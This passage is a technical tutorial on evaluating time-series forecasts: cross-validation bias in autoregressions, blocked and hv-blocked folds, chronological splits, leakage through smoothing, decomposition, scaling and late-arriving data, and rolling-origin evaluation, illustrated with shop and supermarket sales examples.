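Let each value be $y_i=\mu_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $\mu_i$ is its true conditional mean and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\tilde\mu_{-i}$ be the prediction for row $i$ from a model fitted on all the other rows. The leave-one-out error is

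$$\tilde\varepsilon_i=y_i-\tilde\mu_{-i}=\varepsilon_i+(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})$$

Squaring it gives three terms:

$$\tilde\varepsilon_i^2=\varepsilon_i^2+(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})^2+2(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})\varepsilon_i$$

Now average over all $T$ rows and take expectations. The noise is uncorrelated with the true mean, so $E[\mu_i\varepsilon_i]=0$, which leaves

$$E\Big[\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\tilde\varepsilon_i^2\Big]=\sigma^2+\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}E(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})^2-\frac2T\sum_{i=1}^{T}E[\tilde\mu_{-i}\varepsilon_i]$$

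The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is the same for every model. The sum of $E(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})^2$ measures how far a model's predictions are from the truth, which is what we want to know. If the cross term, $E[\tilde\mu_{-i}\varepsilon_i]$, is zero, the model closest to the truth has the lowest cross-validation error on average. If the cross term differs between models, cross-validation can favour the wrong one.

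For a linear model, $\tilde\mu_{-i}=x_i\tilde\beta_{-i}$, where $x_i$ contains the inputs in row $i$ and $\tilde\beta_{-i}$ is the coefficient estimated without that row. When the rows are independent, $\tilde\beta_{-i}$ is independent of row $i$. The expectation $E[\varepsilon_i\tilde\mu_{-i}]$ therefore splits into $E[x_i\varepsilon_i]\,E[\tilde\beta_{-i}]$, which is zero because the noise is uncorrelated with the inputs.

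In an AR(1) series, where $y_i=\phi y_{i-1}+\varepsilon_i$, the input is the previous value and the estimated coefficient is

$$\tilde\beta_{-i}=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}y_{j-1}y_j}{\sum_{j\neq i}y_{j-1}^2}$$

Suppose row $i$ is a Wednesday. Leaving it out doesn't remove Wednesday's sales from the sums, because those sales are also the input in Thursday's row. They contain Wednesday's noise $\varepsilon_i$, so the estimated coefficient depends on $\varepsilon_i$ and the expectation no longer factors into a product. Lusompa allows the errors to be a martingale difference sequence, meaning that each error averages zero given all the earlier ones. The cross term can still be nonzero under that assumption, because the coefficient depends on $\varepsilon_i$ through later rows.

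The last observation is an exception because no row comes after it. The coefficient therefore depends only on noise up to $T-1$, and the cross term is exactly zero. This is a chronological split, with training on every earlier row and testing on the final one. The same reasoning applies to any test row whose training rows all come before it.

According to Lusompa, Bergmeir and colleagues assume that the cross term in the decomposition is approximately zero, then study how correlated errors affect the remaining part, the distance between the predictions and the truth. The disagreement is therefore about how good that approximation is.

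Random cross-validation works well for a long series. Lusompa notes that its bias disappears as the series grows, because the estimated coefficient converges to a constant. A short calculation suggests that this happens quickly. The coefficient equals $\phi$ plus $\sum_{j\neq i} y_{j-1}\varepsilon_j$ divided by $\sum_{j\neq i} y_{j-1}^2$. If the divisor were fixed, the cross term would be exactly zero, because every product in it would contain a noise term with mean zero given everything earlier. The bias therefore comes only from random variation in the divisor. With normally distributed noise, it shrinks at least as fast as $1/T^2$, while the squared distance from the truth shrinks as $1/T$. With the shop's 545 rows, the cross term for a one-lag model should be negligible.

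The objection is stronger for short series with strong autocorrelation and for models with many lags. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) reports a related problem in finite samples, where cross-validation can be unreliable for choosing between autoregressions if serial dependence is strong or if the score treats each point separately and so ignores the model's dynamics. Lusompa suggests methods that leave out blocks of data if finite-sample bias is a concern.

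### Blocks and gaps

Three variants of K-fold cross-validation reduce the number of training points that are close in time to test points. Blocked cross-validation skips the shuffling, so each fold is an unbroken block of time. Modified cross-validation keeps the shuffling but deletes every training point within a set distance of any test point. Hv-blocked cross-validation uses unbroken blocks and also deletes the training points next to each end of the test block.

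The table shows one fold of each for a series of 20 points split into five folds of four points. The deletion distance is two, to match a model with two lags.

| Procedure | Test points | Deleted points | Training points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 3, 8, 11, 17 | none | the other 16 |
| Modified | 3, 8, 11, 17 | 1, 2, 4–7, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 19 | 14, 20 |
| Blocked | 9–12 | none | 1–8, 13–20 |
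| hv-blocked | 9–12 | 7, 8, 13, 14 | 1–6, 15–20 |
| Chronological split | 17–20 | none | 1–16 |

In the blocked version, the training row for point 13 uses points 11 and 12 as inputs, and both are test targets. The hv-blocked version deletes that row. If it deletes as many points on each side of the test block as the model has lags, no value appears in both a training row and a test row.

The modified version leaves only two training points. That is extreme because the series is so short, but the method also discards most of the training rows on a longer series. With ten shuffled folds and seven lags, it keeps a training row only if none of the 14 days around it is in the test fold. The chance of that is about $0.9^{14}$, or 23%, so the shop owner would lose more than three quarters of the training rows. An hv-blocked fold deletes at most 14 of about 485 rows.

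How much the deletion helps depends on the model and the target. In *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, Li (2026) generated 3,000 independent random returns and set each day's target to the sum of the next 20. Past returns cannot predict this target, so the true skill is zero, but the targets for neighbouring days share most of their returns. The inputs were four slowly changing moving averages of past returns, and the model was a nearest-neighbour rule that copies the target of the most similar training day.

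Shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave a spurious correlation of 0.32 between predictions and outcomes, while blocked five-fold gave 0.004. Both methods train on 80% of the data, including plenty from after the test points. In the blocked version, only test points near the edges of the 600-day blocks have close neighbours in the training set.

Li then deleted all training points within a given distance of each test point and varied that distance:

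| Steps deleted on each side | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Shuffling failed badly here even though the model's inputs were all computed from past values, as in an autoregression. It failed because the overlapping targets make the errors strongly correlated, which breaks the condition set by Bergmeir and colleagues.

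Li also proves a general bound on the bias from training on future data. If no loss exceeds $M$ in size, the bias is at most $2M\beta(\delta)$. Here $\delta$ is the distance from the test point to the nearest later training point, and $\beta(\delta)$ measures how strongly the past depends on a future that starts $\delta$ steps later. The bound doesn't depend on the amount of future data. It covers the worst possible model, so it can be far too pessimistic for a particular one. Li treats the result for autoregressions as such a case, because the model can't exploit the strong dependence between neighbouring rows.

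### Comparisons on real series

The advice to use blocked cross-validation on stationary series goes back to *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, a 2012 comparison by Bergmeir and Benítez. They pointed out that testing only on the end of a series wastes data. In their experiments they found no practical problem even with shuffled cross-validation, but they still recommended blocking.

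Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, thought these comparisons unfairly favoured cross-validation. The series were stationary and mostly artificial, and cross-validation averaged over several folds while the chronological test used only one block. So they added real series and several kinds of chronological test. Their preprint covered 62 real series, and the version published in 2020 covered 174, each with at least 500 values.

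They had each testing method use only the first 70% of each series to estimate a model's root mean squared error for one-step forecasts. They then retrained the model on that whole 70% and measured its error on the last 30%, which they took as the true error. They scored each testing method by the absolute difference between its estimate and this true error, and ranked eleven methods by that score on every series.

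Besides the four kinds of cross-validation, the methods included a single holdout, which trained on the first 70% of the data and tested on the rest. A repeated holdout used ten random dates, training on a window before each date and testing on a shorter window after it. The remaining methods moved the forecast origin forward in steps. The researchers used a statistical test to classify each series as stationary or non-stationary.

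| Series | Preprint, 62 series | Published version, 174 series |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Shuffled cross-validation best, repeated holdout next (31 series) | Blocked and hv-blocked best, shuffled and modified worst (97 series) |
| Non-stationary | Single and repeated holdout best, shuffled among the worst (31 series) | Repeated holdout best, blocked versions next, shuffled worst (77 series) |

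The result for non-stationary series is more dependable, since repeated holdout did well and shuffling did badly in both versions. For stationary series, shuffled cross-validation fell from best to nearly worst when the sample grew from 31 series to 97. The larger sample deserves more weight, but a result this unstable isn't a strong reason for or against shuffling. The rankings also varied a lot between series, and they don't show how far apart the methods were.

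In the preprint, cross-validation methods tended to underestimate the error, and out-of-sample methods tended to overestimate it. In the published version most methods overestimated it, apparently including blocked cross-validation. The methods that underestimated it were shuffled and modified cross-validation and the two that moved the origin forward one observation at a time.

Training size probably explains some of the holdout's pessimism. A single holdout inside the first 70% of a series trains on only 49% of the whole series, while the model whose error it estimates trains on 70%. Shuffled ten-fold cross-validation trains on 63%, and it also leaves neighbours of the test rows in the training set.

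### The reply, and a rule for choosing

Hewamalage and colleagues criticise the choice of models in this comparison, which used a rule-based regression, a random forest and a penalised linear model. (Bergmeir is an author of both their paper and the 2018 argument for K-fold.) The critics say that none of these models explicitly dealt with non-stationarity. If a model forecasts badly because it can't go beyond the range of its training data, as with the trees on the ship data, they argue that knowing which testing method measures its error best is of limited value.

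Non-stationarity is best dealt with before choosing a test. A regular trend or seasonal cycle is easy to extract and forecast separately, and the remainder may be stationary. For a series that behaves like a random walk, the usual step is differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one. If the transformed series is stationary and the model uses only its lags, K-fold cross-validation is valid.

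The criticism is reasonable, but the comparison is still useful because people do fit random forests to raw series, and they need a test that shows how this harms their forecasts. The preprint also lists how many rounds of differencing each series needed to become trend-stationary, which suggests that version had already dealt with some of the problem. Differencing doesn't remove other kinds of drift, such as a change in the variance.

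Hewamalage and colleagues choose the evaluation method mainly by the length of the series. Unless the series is short, they prefer rolling-origin evaluation, which moves the forecast origin forward through the data and always trains on the past. The earliest origins in a short series leave too little data to train on, so for short series they recommend K-fold cross-validation, after dealing with non-stationarity and checking the errors for autocorrelation. Models that carry an internal state need rolling-origin evaluation at any length, but the shortage of training data is less of a problem for exponential smoothing, which can be fitted to very little data.

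Cerqueira and colleagues tested for an effect of series length and found hardly any. In the published study, they cut 90 series to 1,000 values and repeated the comparison with increasing amounts of the data, and the methods' ranking stayed about the same. So the rule is based more on the argument about small training sets than on measured differences in how well the methods estimate the error.

### Estimating an error and choosing a model

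The owner may want a test to estimate how large next week's errors will be or to choose among several models. A method can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose two models have true errors of 10 and 11 items. A method that estimates them as 10.6 and 10.4 is off by only 0.6 each time but picks the worse model, while a method that estimates them as 8 and 9 is off by 2 each time but picks the better one.

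In *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) compared ten testing methods on 3,111 series, 2,937 of them daily series from the M4 forecasting competition. Each method chose among 50 autoregressive models using the first 70% of a series, and the researchers then compared the chosen model with the best of the 50 on the last 30%. The table gives results for seven of the methods. The loss is the typical percentage by which the chosen model's root mean squared error exceeded the best model's.

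| Method | Picked the best model | Loss, all series | Loss, 371 series under 1,000 values | Loss, 2,740 longer series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% | 0.25% |
| hv-blocked | 10% | 0.30% | 1.28% | 0.26% |
| Modified | 7% | 0.30% | 1.33% | 0.26% |
| Shuffled | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% | 0.29% |
| Rolling origin, expanding window | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% | 0.24% |
| Repeated holdout | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% | 0.30% |
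| Single holdout | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% | 0.51% |

Every method picked the best model more often than the 2% expected from a random choice, but usually still missed it. The models picked instead were mostly only slightly less accurate, which suggests that many of the 50 models forecast about equally well. Shuffled cross-validation was one of the worst methods for estimating the error, but for choosing a model it was only 0.04 percentage points behind the best method. On the shorter series it was second best of the seven methods. The single holdout was clearly the worst, and the researchers advise against it unless the sample is large.

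Shuffling does little harm here, probably because it understates the errors of all the candidates by similar amounts, so their order barely changes. All 50 models had only lagged values as inputs, so none was especially able to match test points to their neighbours in the training set. On the icebreaker data, the random split greatly understated the errors of the tree-based models but not those of the linear ones, and it reversed the ranking. The 2021 study therefore justifies tolerating shuffling when comparing autoregressions, but not when some candidates have slowly changing inputs.

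When a single model learns from many series at once, cross-validation can split the data by series as well as by time. For example, the owner of a chain of shops could train a model on the earlier sales of some shops and test it on the later sales of the others. This keeps the time order and also tests whether the model carries over to a shop it has never seen. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, 2026) compared six versions of this method with the ordinary chronological test, using ten kinds of neural network on eleven datasets.

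When 30% of the series were new at test time, the chronological test estimated error most accurately, but the models chosen with it had the worst average rank. Their error relative to a seasonal naive forecast averaged 0.883, compared with 0.857 to 0.877 for models chosen by splitting across series. When every series was already in the training data, the chronological test was best for both estimating error and choosing models. The models chosen with it had an average relative error of 0.849, compared with 0.859 to 0.871 for the others.

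The evidence that splitting across series leads to better choices is weaker than it appears from the averages. Much of the gap comes from one weather dataset with only 21 series, on which the chronological test's choices scored 1.115 and the others scored between 0.920 and 0.976. Without that dataset, the chronological test's average is 0.859, and the other six range from 0.850 to 0.870.

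## Cutting the series and keeping the future out

A chronological split doesn't need the series to be stationary or the errors to be uncorrelated, because every training value comes before every test value. But future information can still leak across a correctly placed cut, for instance if someone smoothed the whole series before splitting it.

### One split, step by step

The shop's 546 days are too few to divide into three useful blocks, so the next example is a supermarket with seven years of daily sales, from 1 January 2019 to 31 December 2025. Its manager orders long-life goods every evening and needs forecasts for the next 28 days.

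1. Fix the horizon, because the later steps depend on it. Here it is 28 days.
2. Cut the series by date. The years 2019 to 2023 are the training block, 2024 is the validation block and 2025 is the test block.
3. Build the windows. A window is one example for the model: the 56 days of sales up to an origin as inputs, and the 28 days after it as targets. (The 56 is a choice, which the manager could also tune.) A window belongs to a block only if all 28 targets fall inside that block.
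4. Fit the transformations on the training block. If the model needs scaled data, calculate the average and standard deviation from 2019–2023 and apply them unchanged to 2024.
5. Tune on the validation block. Fit each candidate on the training windows, score it on the validation windows and keep the settings with the lowest error.
6. Refit the chosen model with those settings on 2019–2024, recalculating the transformations on the same six years. Without this step, the model would forecast 2025 having learned nothing from 2024.
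7. Forecast 2025 and report the error. Do this once.

| Block | Target dates | First origin | Last origin | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | up to 31 Dec 2023 | 25 Feb 2019 | 3 Dec 2023 | 1,743 |
| Validation | 2024 | 31 Dec 2023 | 3 Dec 2024 | 339 |
| Training after the refit | up to 31 Dec 2024 | 25 Feb 2019 | 3 Dec 2024 | 2,109 |
| Test | 2025 | 31 Dec 2024 | 3 Dec 2025 | 338 |

The model's coefficients stay as they were on 31 December 2024 while the forecast origin moves through 2025. If some days of sales are missing, Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026) advise leaving missing targets missing, because a model that learns from filled-in values gets credit for reproducing the filling rule (*Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*).

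Testing only once matters because the lowest of several test errors is partly luck. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, simulated 100 random walks, on which no model can beat the naive forecast except by chance, and ran ten models on each. The model with the lowest test error beat the naive forecast on 32% of the walks, compared with 25% for the model chosen by cross-validation inside the training period. Most of the false wins therefore came from the test set being only 60 months long, and choosing the model by its test error added the rest. In Roth's classification datasets, choosing among models by their test scores raised the AUC by 0.040 on average.

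Testing once can mean passing over a better model. On US unemployment data, Gogas used cross-validation to select a linear regression, whose error 12 months ahead was 16% above the naive forecast's. Gradient boosting, one of the rejected models, had an error 19% below the naive forecast's. The test period included April 2020, when unemployment jumped from 4.4% to 14.8%, and that jump dominated every model's errors. Gogas treats the gradient boosting result as a hypothesis to check on new data, which seems right given how much one month contributed to it.

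### Windows that cross the cut

A test window may include inputs from the training period, but no training window may have a target in the test period.

The first half allows the forecast made on 31 December 2024 to use sales from 6 November onwards. The manager would have had those figures that evening, so the forecast can use them even though the model also trained on them. Some people, trying to be strict, sometimes build the windows separately inside each block. The first test origin would then be 25 February 2025, and the test would lose 56 of its 338 windows and include no forecasts for January.

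It is easy to let future data into training by sorting windows by origin instead of by target. Suppose every window with an origin up to 30 December 2024 goes into training. The 27 windows with origins from 4 to 30 December have targets that run into January, which include 378 target values from 2025. The model therefore trains on sales it is later tested on. Only the first 27 test windows contain any of these days, so the damage to a full year's score is limited, but in a 28-day test block, 27 of the 28 days would be contaminated.

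Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, tried to measure this kind of leak. They used an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, to forecast daily mean temperature from 1,462 days of records. In the "leaky" condition, they built all the windows first and then split them. In the "clean" condition, they split the days first and then built windows inside each part. The table gives the root mean squared error for ten-day windows at three settings of the "lag step", which appears to be how many days ahead the model forecasts.

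| Testing method | Days ahead | Split first (clean) | Windows first (leaky) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single split, 80/20 | 1 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.2% |
| | 2 | 1.75 | 1.80 | −2.5% |
| | 3 | 2.03 | 1.98 | 2.6% |
| Split with validation block, 70/10/20 | 1 | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.9% |
| | 2 | 1.88 | 1.85 | 1.6% |
| | 3 | 2.61 | 2.48 | 5.0% |
| Ten-fold, unshuffled | 1 | 1.94 | 1.86 | 3.7% |
| | 2 | 2.09 | 1.68 | 19.3% |
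| | 3 | 2.89 | 2.30 | 20.5% |

The small effects for the simple splits are about what would be expected from the window rule. Each window has a single target, so when Albelali and Ahmed cut the list of windows in date order, no test target was also a training target. The test windows included inputs from the training period, but a real forecaster could use those too. A difference of 2.5% in the wrong direction suggests that most of these figures are noise between training runs.

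The ten-fold results don't isolate the effect of leakage. Each fold is a continuous stretch of time, so in both conditions the model trains on data from after the test block in nine folds out of ten. The clean condition only removes the windows that overlap the edges of the block.

That overlap is too small to explain a 19% reduction. At two days ahead, a fold has about 145 test windows, and only the last 11 have a target that also appears among the inputs of a training window. Predicting those 11 perfectly would have reduced the mean squared error by roughly 8%, assuming they were no harder than the rest, but the mean squared error fell by 35%.

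Something else must have contributed. The standard deviation across repeated runs was 0.47 in the clean condition and 0.01 in the leaky one, so a few bad runs may have raised the clean average. The leaky error was also lower two days ahead than one day ahead, the reverse of the usual pattern. If the researchers joined the training days on either side of the test block before building windows, some of the clean windows would have jumped straight from one season to another. The experiment is reasonable evidence that window order matters little in a simple split with one target per window, but its 20% figure is weak evidence of how much leakage distorts measured error.

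### When to leave a gap

Sorting windows by target already leaves a gap between the training and test origins. The last training origin is 3 December 2024 and the first test origin is 31 December, so the 27 origins between them belong to neither block. The sales data has no gap, since the last training target is 31 December and the first test target is 1 January.

Gogas gives the same rule for a model that forecasts a single lead time $h$, where it is easier to overlook. If the table has one row per origin and the cut falls between two rows, the last training rows have targets dated up to $h-1$ steps after the first test origin. No test row shares those targets, but they would not have been available at the first test origin. Deleting the last $h-1$ training rows fixes this. 4Cast Lab, the forecasting program that Gogas describes, does so only if the user asks for it.

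The gap has to be longer if the figures arrive late. Suppose each store's sales reach head office after a delay of $d$ days. At origin $T$ the latest available value is $y_{T-d}$, so that is also the latest possible training target, and the number of origins to leave out between training and test becomes

$$h+d-1$$

With a 28-day horizon and a three-day delay, this is 30. The inputs of every training and test window must also stop three days before the origin. Similarly, if staff take two weeks to check a newly fitted model before using it, the test should leave two weeks between the last training target and the first forecast.

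Autocorrelation alone does not justify a gap between training and test data in a chronological split. Blocked cross-validation needs one because the model trains on both sides of the test block. A forecaster on 31 December has that day's sales, so withholding them makes the measured error too high. For the AR(1) series with $\phi=0.9$, withholding the last seven days of inputs turns a one-day forecast into an eight-day one and raises the error variance from $\sigma^2$ to $4.29\sigma^2$.

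### Smoothing and decomposition

Daily sales are noisy, so the manager might smooth them before fitting anything. A centred seven-day average replaces each day with the mean of that day and the three days on either side:

$$m_t=\frac{y_{t-3}+y_{t-2}+\dots+y_{t+3}}{7}$$

If the manager calculates this on the whole series and then cuts at the right date, the value for 29 December 2024 contains the sales of 1 January 2025. A model that has both the raw and the smoothed sales as inputs can get the January figure back exactly. At an origin $T$,

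$$y_{T+1}=7m_{T-2}-(y_{T-5}+y_{T-4}+\dots+y_T)$$

The next two days follow in the same way from $m_{T-1}$ and $m_T$. A linear regression will find these formulas because they fit the training data perfectly. On a random walk, the expected squared error falls to zero for the first three days, and from $h\sigma^2$ to $(h-3)\sigma^2$ at longer lead times $h$. The average over a seven-day horizon falls from $4\sigma^2$ to $1.43\sigma^2$. So even a linear model, which gains little from a shuffled split, can exploit this leak.

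A trailing average uses only the last seven days, so it keeps future values out but reacts late to changes. According to *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025), moving averages and exponential smoothing can work from past values alone. Kernel smoothing and LOESS, which fits small regressions around each point, use values on both sides, and Fourier and wavelet methods use the entire series.

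Decomposition carries a much greater risk of leaking the future into training. It splits a series into components, from fast fluctuations to slow swings, that add up to the original. Forecasters then model each component separately and add the forecasts together. The slow components carry the most risk, because a smooth curve fitted to the whole series already bends before the split towards the values that come after it.

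Hewamalage and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated random walk. They split the series using empirical mode decomposition, forecast the components with random forests, and modelled the remainder with ARIMA, a standard statistical model. They forecast 20 steps from each of 50 origins, giving 1,000 test steps. In the leaking version they decomposed the whole series once, and in the other they decomposed only the training data, repeating this at each origin.

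| Forecast | RMSE | p-value for the difference from naive |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.46 | – |
| Decomposition of the whole series | 3.12 | 0.067 |
| Decomposition of the training data only | 5.65 | 0.0000019 |

A model that beats the naive forecast on a random walk must have used future data or done so by chance. With a p-value of 0.067 and a single simulated series, chance is a possible explanation. The comparison between the two versions of the model provides much stronger evidence. The same method went from well behind the naive forecast to slightly ahead of it, and its mean squared error fell by more than two-thirds.

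The 5.65 may be worse than a careful decomposition would score. The researchers still decomposed each training set all at once, so the components for a day in the middle of the training data depended on the days after it. The forests could learn to rely on that information, which was not available at the forecast origin. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) describes the underlying problem, which is that extending the decomposed period can change the component values for every past date. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) adds that a model trained on the old components may no longer fit the new ones.

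Decomposing a series after the train-test cut isn't enough to prevent leakage. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *VMDNet* that some studies do this but still leak future values, because they decompose a whole block and then cut windows from it. Their model decomposes each input window separately, so the components depend only on values available at the forecast origin. In a test on hourly Polish electricity demand, with 336 hours of input and a 336-hour horizon, the mean squared error was 0.231 with the decomposition and 0.249 without it. A gain of about 7% is plausible for a series with strong daily and weekly cycles, and it is far smaller than the gains leakage can produce.

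*Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) lists two other remedies. One is to extend the series with a simple forecast before decomposing it, so that the origin isn't at the edge. The other, walk-forward decomposition, is to decompose the series up to the origin and use only the most recent component values as inputs. All of these remedies take more computing than a single decomposition, which is probably one reason people still make the mistake of decomposing only once.

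The loss from using only past data can be small. *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends* (Hossain and Gani, 2026) uses satellite records to predict whether meltwater lakes on the Greenland ice sheet will drain, refreeze or disappear under snow. Researchers usually prepare such data by interpolating across gaps, applying centred smoothing and computing statistics for the whole season, all of which use later observations. When Hossain and Gani replaced these steps with versions that use only past observations, such as carrying the last observation forward, the score dropped by at most 1.3 percentage points.

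Interpolation is the easiest of these leaks to miss. If the supermarket's tills failed on 31 December 2024, filling the gap with a straight line between 30 December and 1 January would put half of the first test value into the last input.

### Why scaling usually matters less

Scaling also uses the whole series if the manager does it before the cut. It replaces each value with $z_t=(y_t-\bar y)/s$, where $\bar y$ is the average and $s$ the standard deviation. Calculating both from all seven years is a leak, but it shifts and stretches every day's value by the same amount. After converting back to items sold, an ordinary linear regression with an intercept gives the same forecasts whichever average and standard deviation the manager used. A decision tree does too, because scaling keeps the values in the same order. Forecasts from penalised regressions and neural networks do depend on the scale,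 though usually not by much.

A centred average gives the model more information about the test targets than scaling does, because it includes a sum of the days the model has to predict, whereas scaling adds only two numbers that summarise 2,557 days.

Evidence from ordinary tabular data is similar. In Roth's datasets, scaling before the split changed the AUC by no more than 0.005. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared five kinds of leakage on eight datasets, and the largest and most consistent gains came from steps that used the labels or reused held-out rows.

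Choosing input variables on the full dataset can inflate cross-validation scores. Gogas generated 80 rows of data with 120 predictors of pure noise. Selecting the predictors once on all 80 rows gave a cross-validated AUC of 0.77, even though the model had no skill. Selecting them again inside each fold gave 0.42, no better than guessing. Filling in missing values and clipping outliers moved the scores by 0.03 or less.

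Scaling before splitting is still risky. *bioLeak* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Moscovich and Rosset that preprocessing can bias cross-validation even when it doesn't use the targets. Scaling could also leak a good deal in forecasting when one model is trained on many series. If each series is scaled over all seven years, its average over those years is exactly zero. The years 2019–2024 have about six times as many days as 2025, so if their scaled average is −0.05, the average for 2025 has to be +0.30. A model of one series can't easily use this, but a model trained on thousands could learn that values below zero tend to climb back, and it would be right in the test year partly because the scaling forced them to.

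Computing scaling statistics from the training period alone has a drawback when the series drifts, since an average from 2019–2023 may be far from the level in 2025. *Tiny-TSM* (2025), which describes a small forecasting model for many kinds of series, instead scales each value with a rolling average and standard deviation of past values only. It also gives the model the changes in those statistics, so that the rolling adjustment doesn't hide them. The tourism study fixed the minimum and maximum on its training sample, so some test values could fall outside the range. That is harmless for its network, which has a linear output, but a tree-based model couldn't predict values beyond the training range.

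### Inputs that nobody would have had in time

A date in a spreadsheet usually records when something happened, not when the figure became available. In the United States, the first estimate of a quarter's GDP normally comes out about a month after the quarter ends. The government revises it in each of the next two months and again in later years. At the end of 1989, Stock and Watson's imagined economist would not yet have had the fourth-quarter figure, but a file downloaded today contains it, with many later corrections. A faithful test needs both the release date of each input and the value as first published. If nobody kept the old versions, the analyst should at least shift each input by its usual publication delay.

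Weather inputs cause the same difficulty, as in the wave hindcasts driven by the winds that actually blew. Khan and colleagues call a model's output an estimate if it uses measurements from the same time, and a forecast if it uses only what was available when it was issued. They tested on a solar plant in Porto. The weather forecast that started at midnight on one day had to cover every hour of the next, so lead times ran from 25 to 48 hours. The latest full day of plant output available was from the day before the forecast was issued.

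Time stamps can cause the same type of error. Khan and colleagues found that the plant's power readings were averages over the hour before each stamp, while the weather model's sunlight values applied to the instant of the stamp. Averaging the two sunlight values on either side of the hour raised the correlation with power from 0.889 to 0.912. This mismatch only reduced accuracy. But if a sensor stamps its averages at the start of the hour, a reading marked 14:00 includes power up to 15:00, and a forecast issued at 14:00 that uses it includes an hour of future data.

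The lead time can also be shorter in practice than the stated one. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a model that forecasts one day ahead from summary figures for the whole of the current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so users who work from nine to five will see the forecast the next morning, on the day it predicts.

If the supermarket's manager places orders at 5 p.m., the day's total is still incomplete, so each forecast has to start from yesterday's total and reach one day further ahead. On a random walk, this raises the expected squared error at lead time $h$ from $h\sigma^2$ to $(h+1)\sigma^2$, which doubles it for tomorrow but adds under 4% at 28 days. Ending the accounting day at 5 p.m. would avoid the extra day, though Hewamalage and colleagues warn that it may cause other problems.

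### Series that contain each other's future

Many current forecasters train one model on a large collection of series. If the series cover different periods, training data from one can overlap the test period of another, even when each series is cut correctly. Suppose the training part of one sales series runs to the end of 2021, and the test part of another starts in January 2020. The model can then use what it learned about the pandemic's effect on sales in the first series to forecast the second.

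When a model is trained on many series, the training data for one series can cover the period in which another is tested. Hewamalage and colleagues say this is rarely a big problem in real applications, where the series usually line up in time. It can easily happen in the M3 and M4 collections, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues assembled for forecasting competitions, because the test part of each series is its last few values and the series end at different times.

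Some collections contain the same data twice. *tsdataleaks* (Talagala, 2024) describes a program for finding such cases. The program takes the last few training values of one series and slides them along every other series, calculating the correlation at each position. Where the correlation is perfect, the next values in the other series may be the hidden test values or a rescaled copy of them.

Talagala ran the program on the yearly series of the first M competition, whose test part is six years long, and required a perfect correlation over six values. It found seven matches, three of which would have helped a competitor. A match at the end of the other series doesn't help, because no values follow it. Two stretches can also correlate perfectly without copying if both are straight lines, so each match needs to be checked by eye.

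Competitors benefited from this kind of leak in M4. Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020) forecast the next 14 days of each of its 4,227 daily series, which ranged from 93 to 9,919 days long. They combined five statistical methods with one they called the correlator, which used similarities between series. When the organisers published the true values, the team found that the correlator accounted for most of their gain over a constant naive forecast. They attributed part of its success to leakage, which arose partly because the test periods of different series fell at different times. They suggested that future competitions publish the actual dates.

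When dates are available, every series should be cut on the same day. A chain that trains one model on all its supermarkets should end the training data on 31 December 2024 for every store. If it held out the last 365 days of each store instead, a store that closed in June 2023 would have a test year beginning in mid-2022, and the other stores' training data would cover the same months.

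## Running a hindcast over many past dates

After the supermarket chain cuts every store's series on 31 December 2024, the quickest test is a single forecast of the next 28 days. This gives each store one error at each lead time, and all 28 errors come from January. Tashman's *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000) reviewed how forecasters ran their tests and argued against relying on a single forecast origin. As Hewamalage and colleagues restate the argument, a test needs enough forecasts at each lead time, and its result should not depend on the phase of business it falls in.

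One error per lead time is very little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Even on a random walk with normally distributed noise, where the average error grows steadily with lead time, the naive forecast's seven-day error from a single origin is smaller than its one-day error about 22% of the time.

The M forecasting competitions used a single origin, according to *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026). They averaged over thousands of series, which helps with the first problem but not always with the second. M5, the fifth competition, used daily sales at Walmart stores, and those series all end on the same day, so every score came from the same 28 days.

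The usual method is rolling-origin evaluation, which repeats the hindcast from successively later dates, called origins. Some people call it time series cross-validation or prequential evaluation.

### The procedure and a worked example

```
Given: series y[1..N], first origin T0, step s, horizon H,
       window ("expanding" or a length W), refit interval r

T = T0
k = 0
while T + H <= N:
    if k is a multiple of r:
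        start = 1 if the window is expanding, else T - W + 1
        fit the scaling and the model on y[start..T]
    for h = 1 to H:
        f = forecast of y[T+h], using no data after T
        store T, h, f, y[T+h], y[T+h] - f
    T = T + s
    k = k + 1

Average the stored errors separately for each h
```

The refit interval r is measured in origins, so the model is refit at every origin when r = 1 and at every fourth origin when r = 4. Between refits, the model keeps its old coefficients but receives the latest values as inputs.

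Suppose a café has daily sales for 2022 and 2023, which is 730 values. The first origin is day 365, Saturday 31 December 2022, and both the step and the horizon are seven days. The origins are then days 365, 372, 379 and so on up to 722. An origin on day 729 would need sales up to day 736, which don't exist, so the loop stops there. The number of origins is

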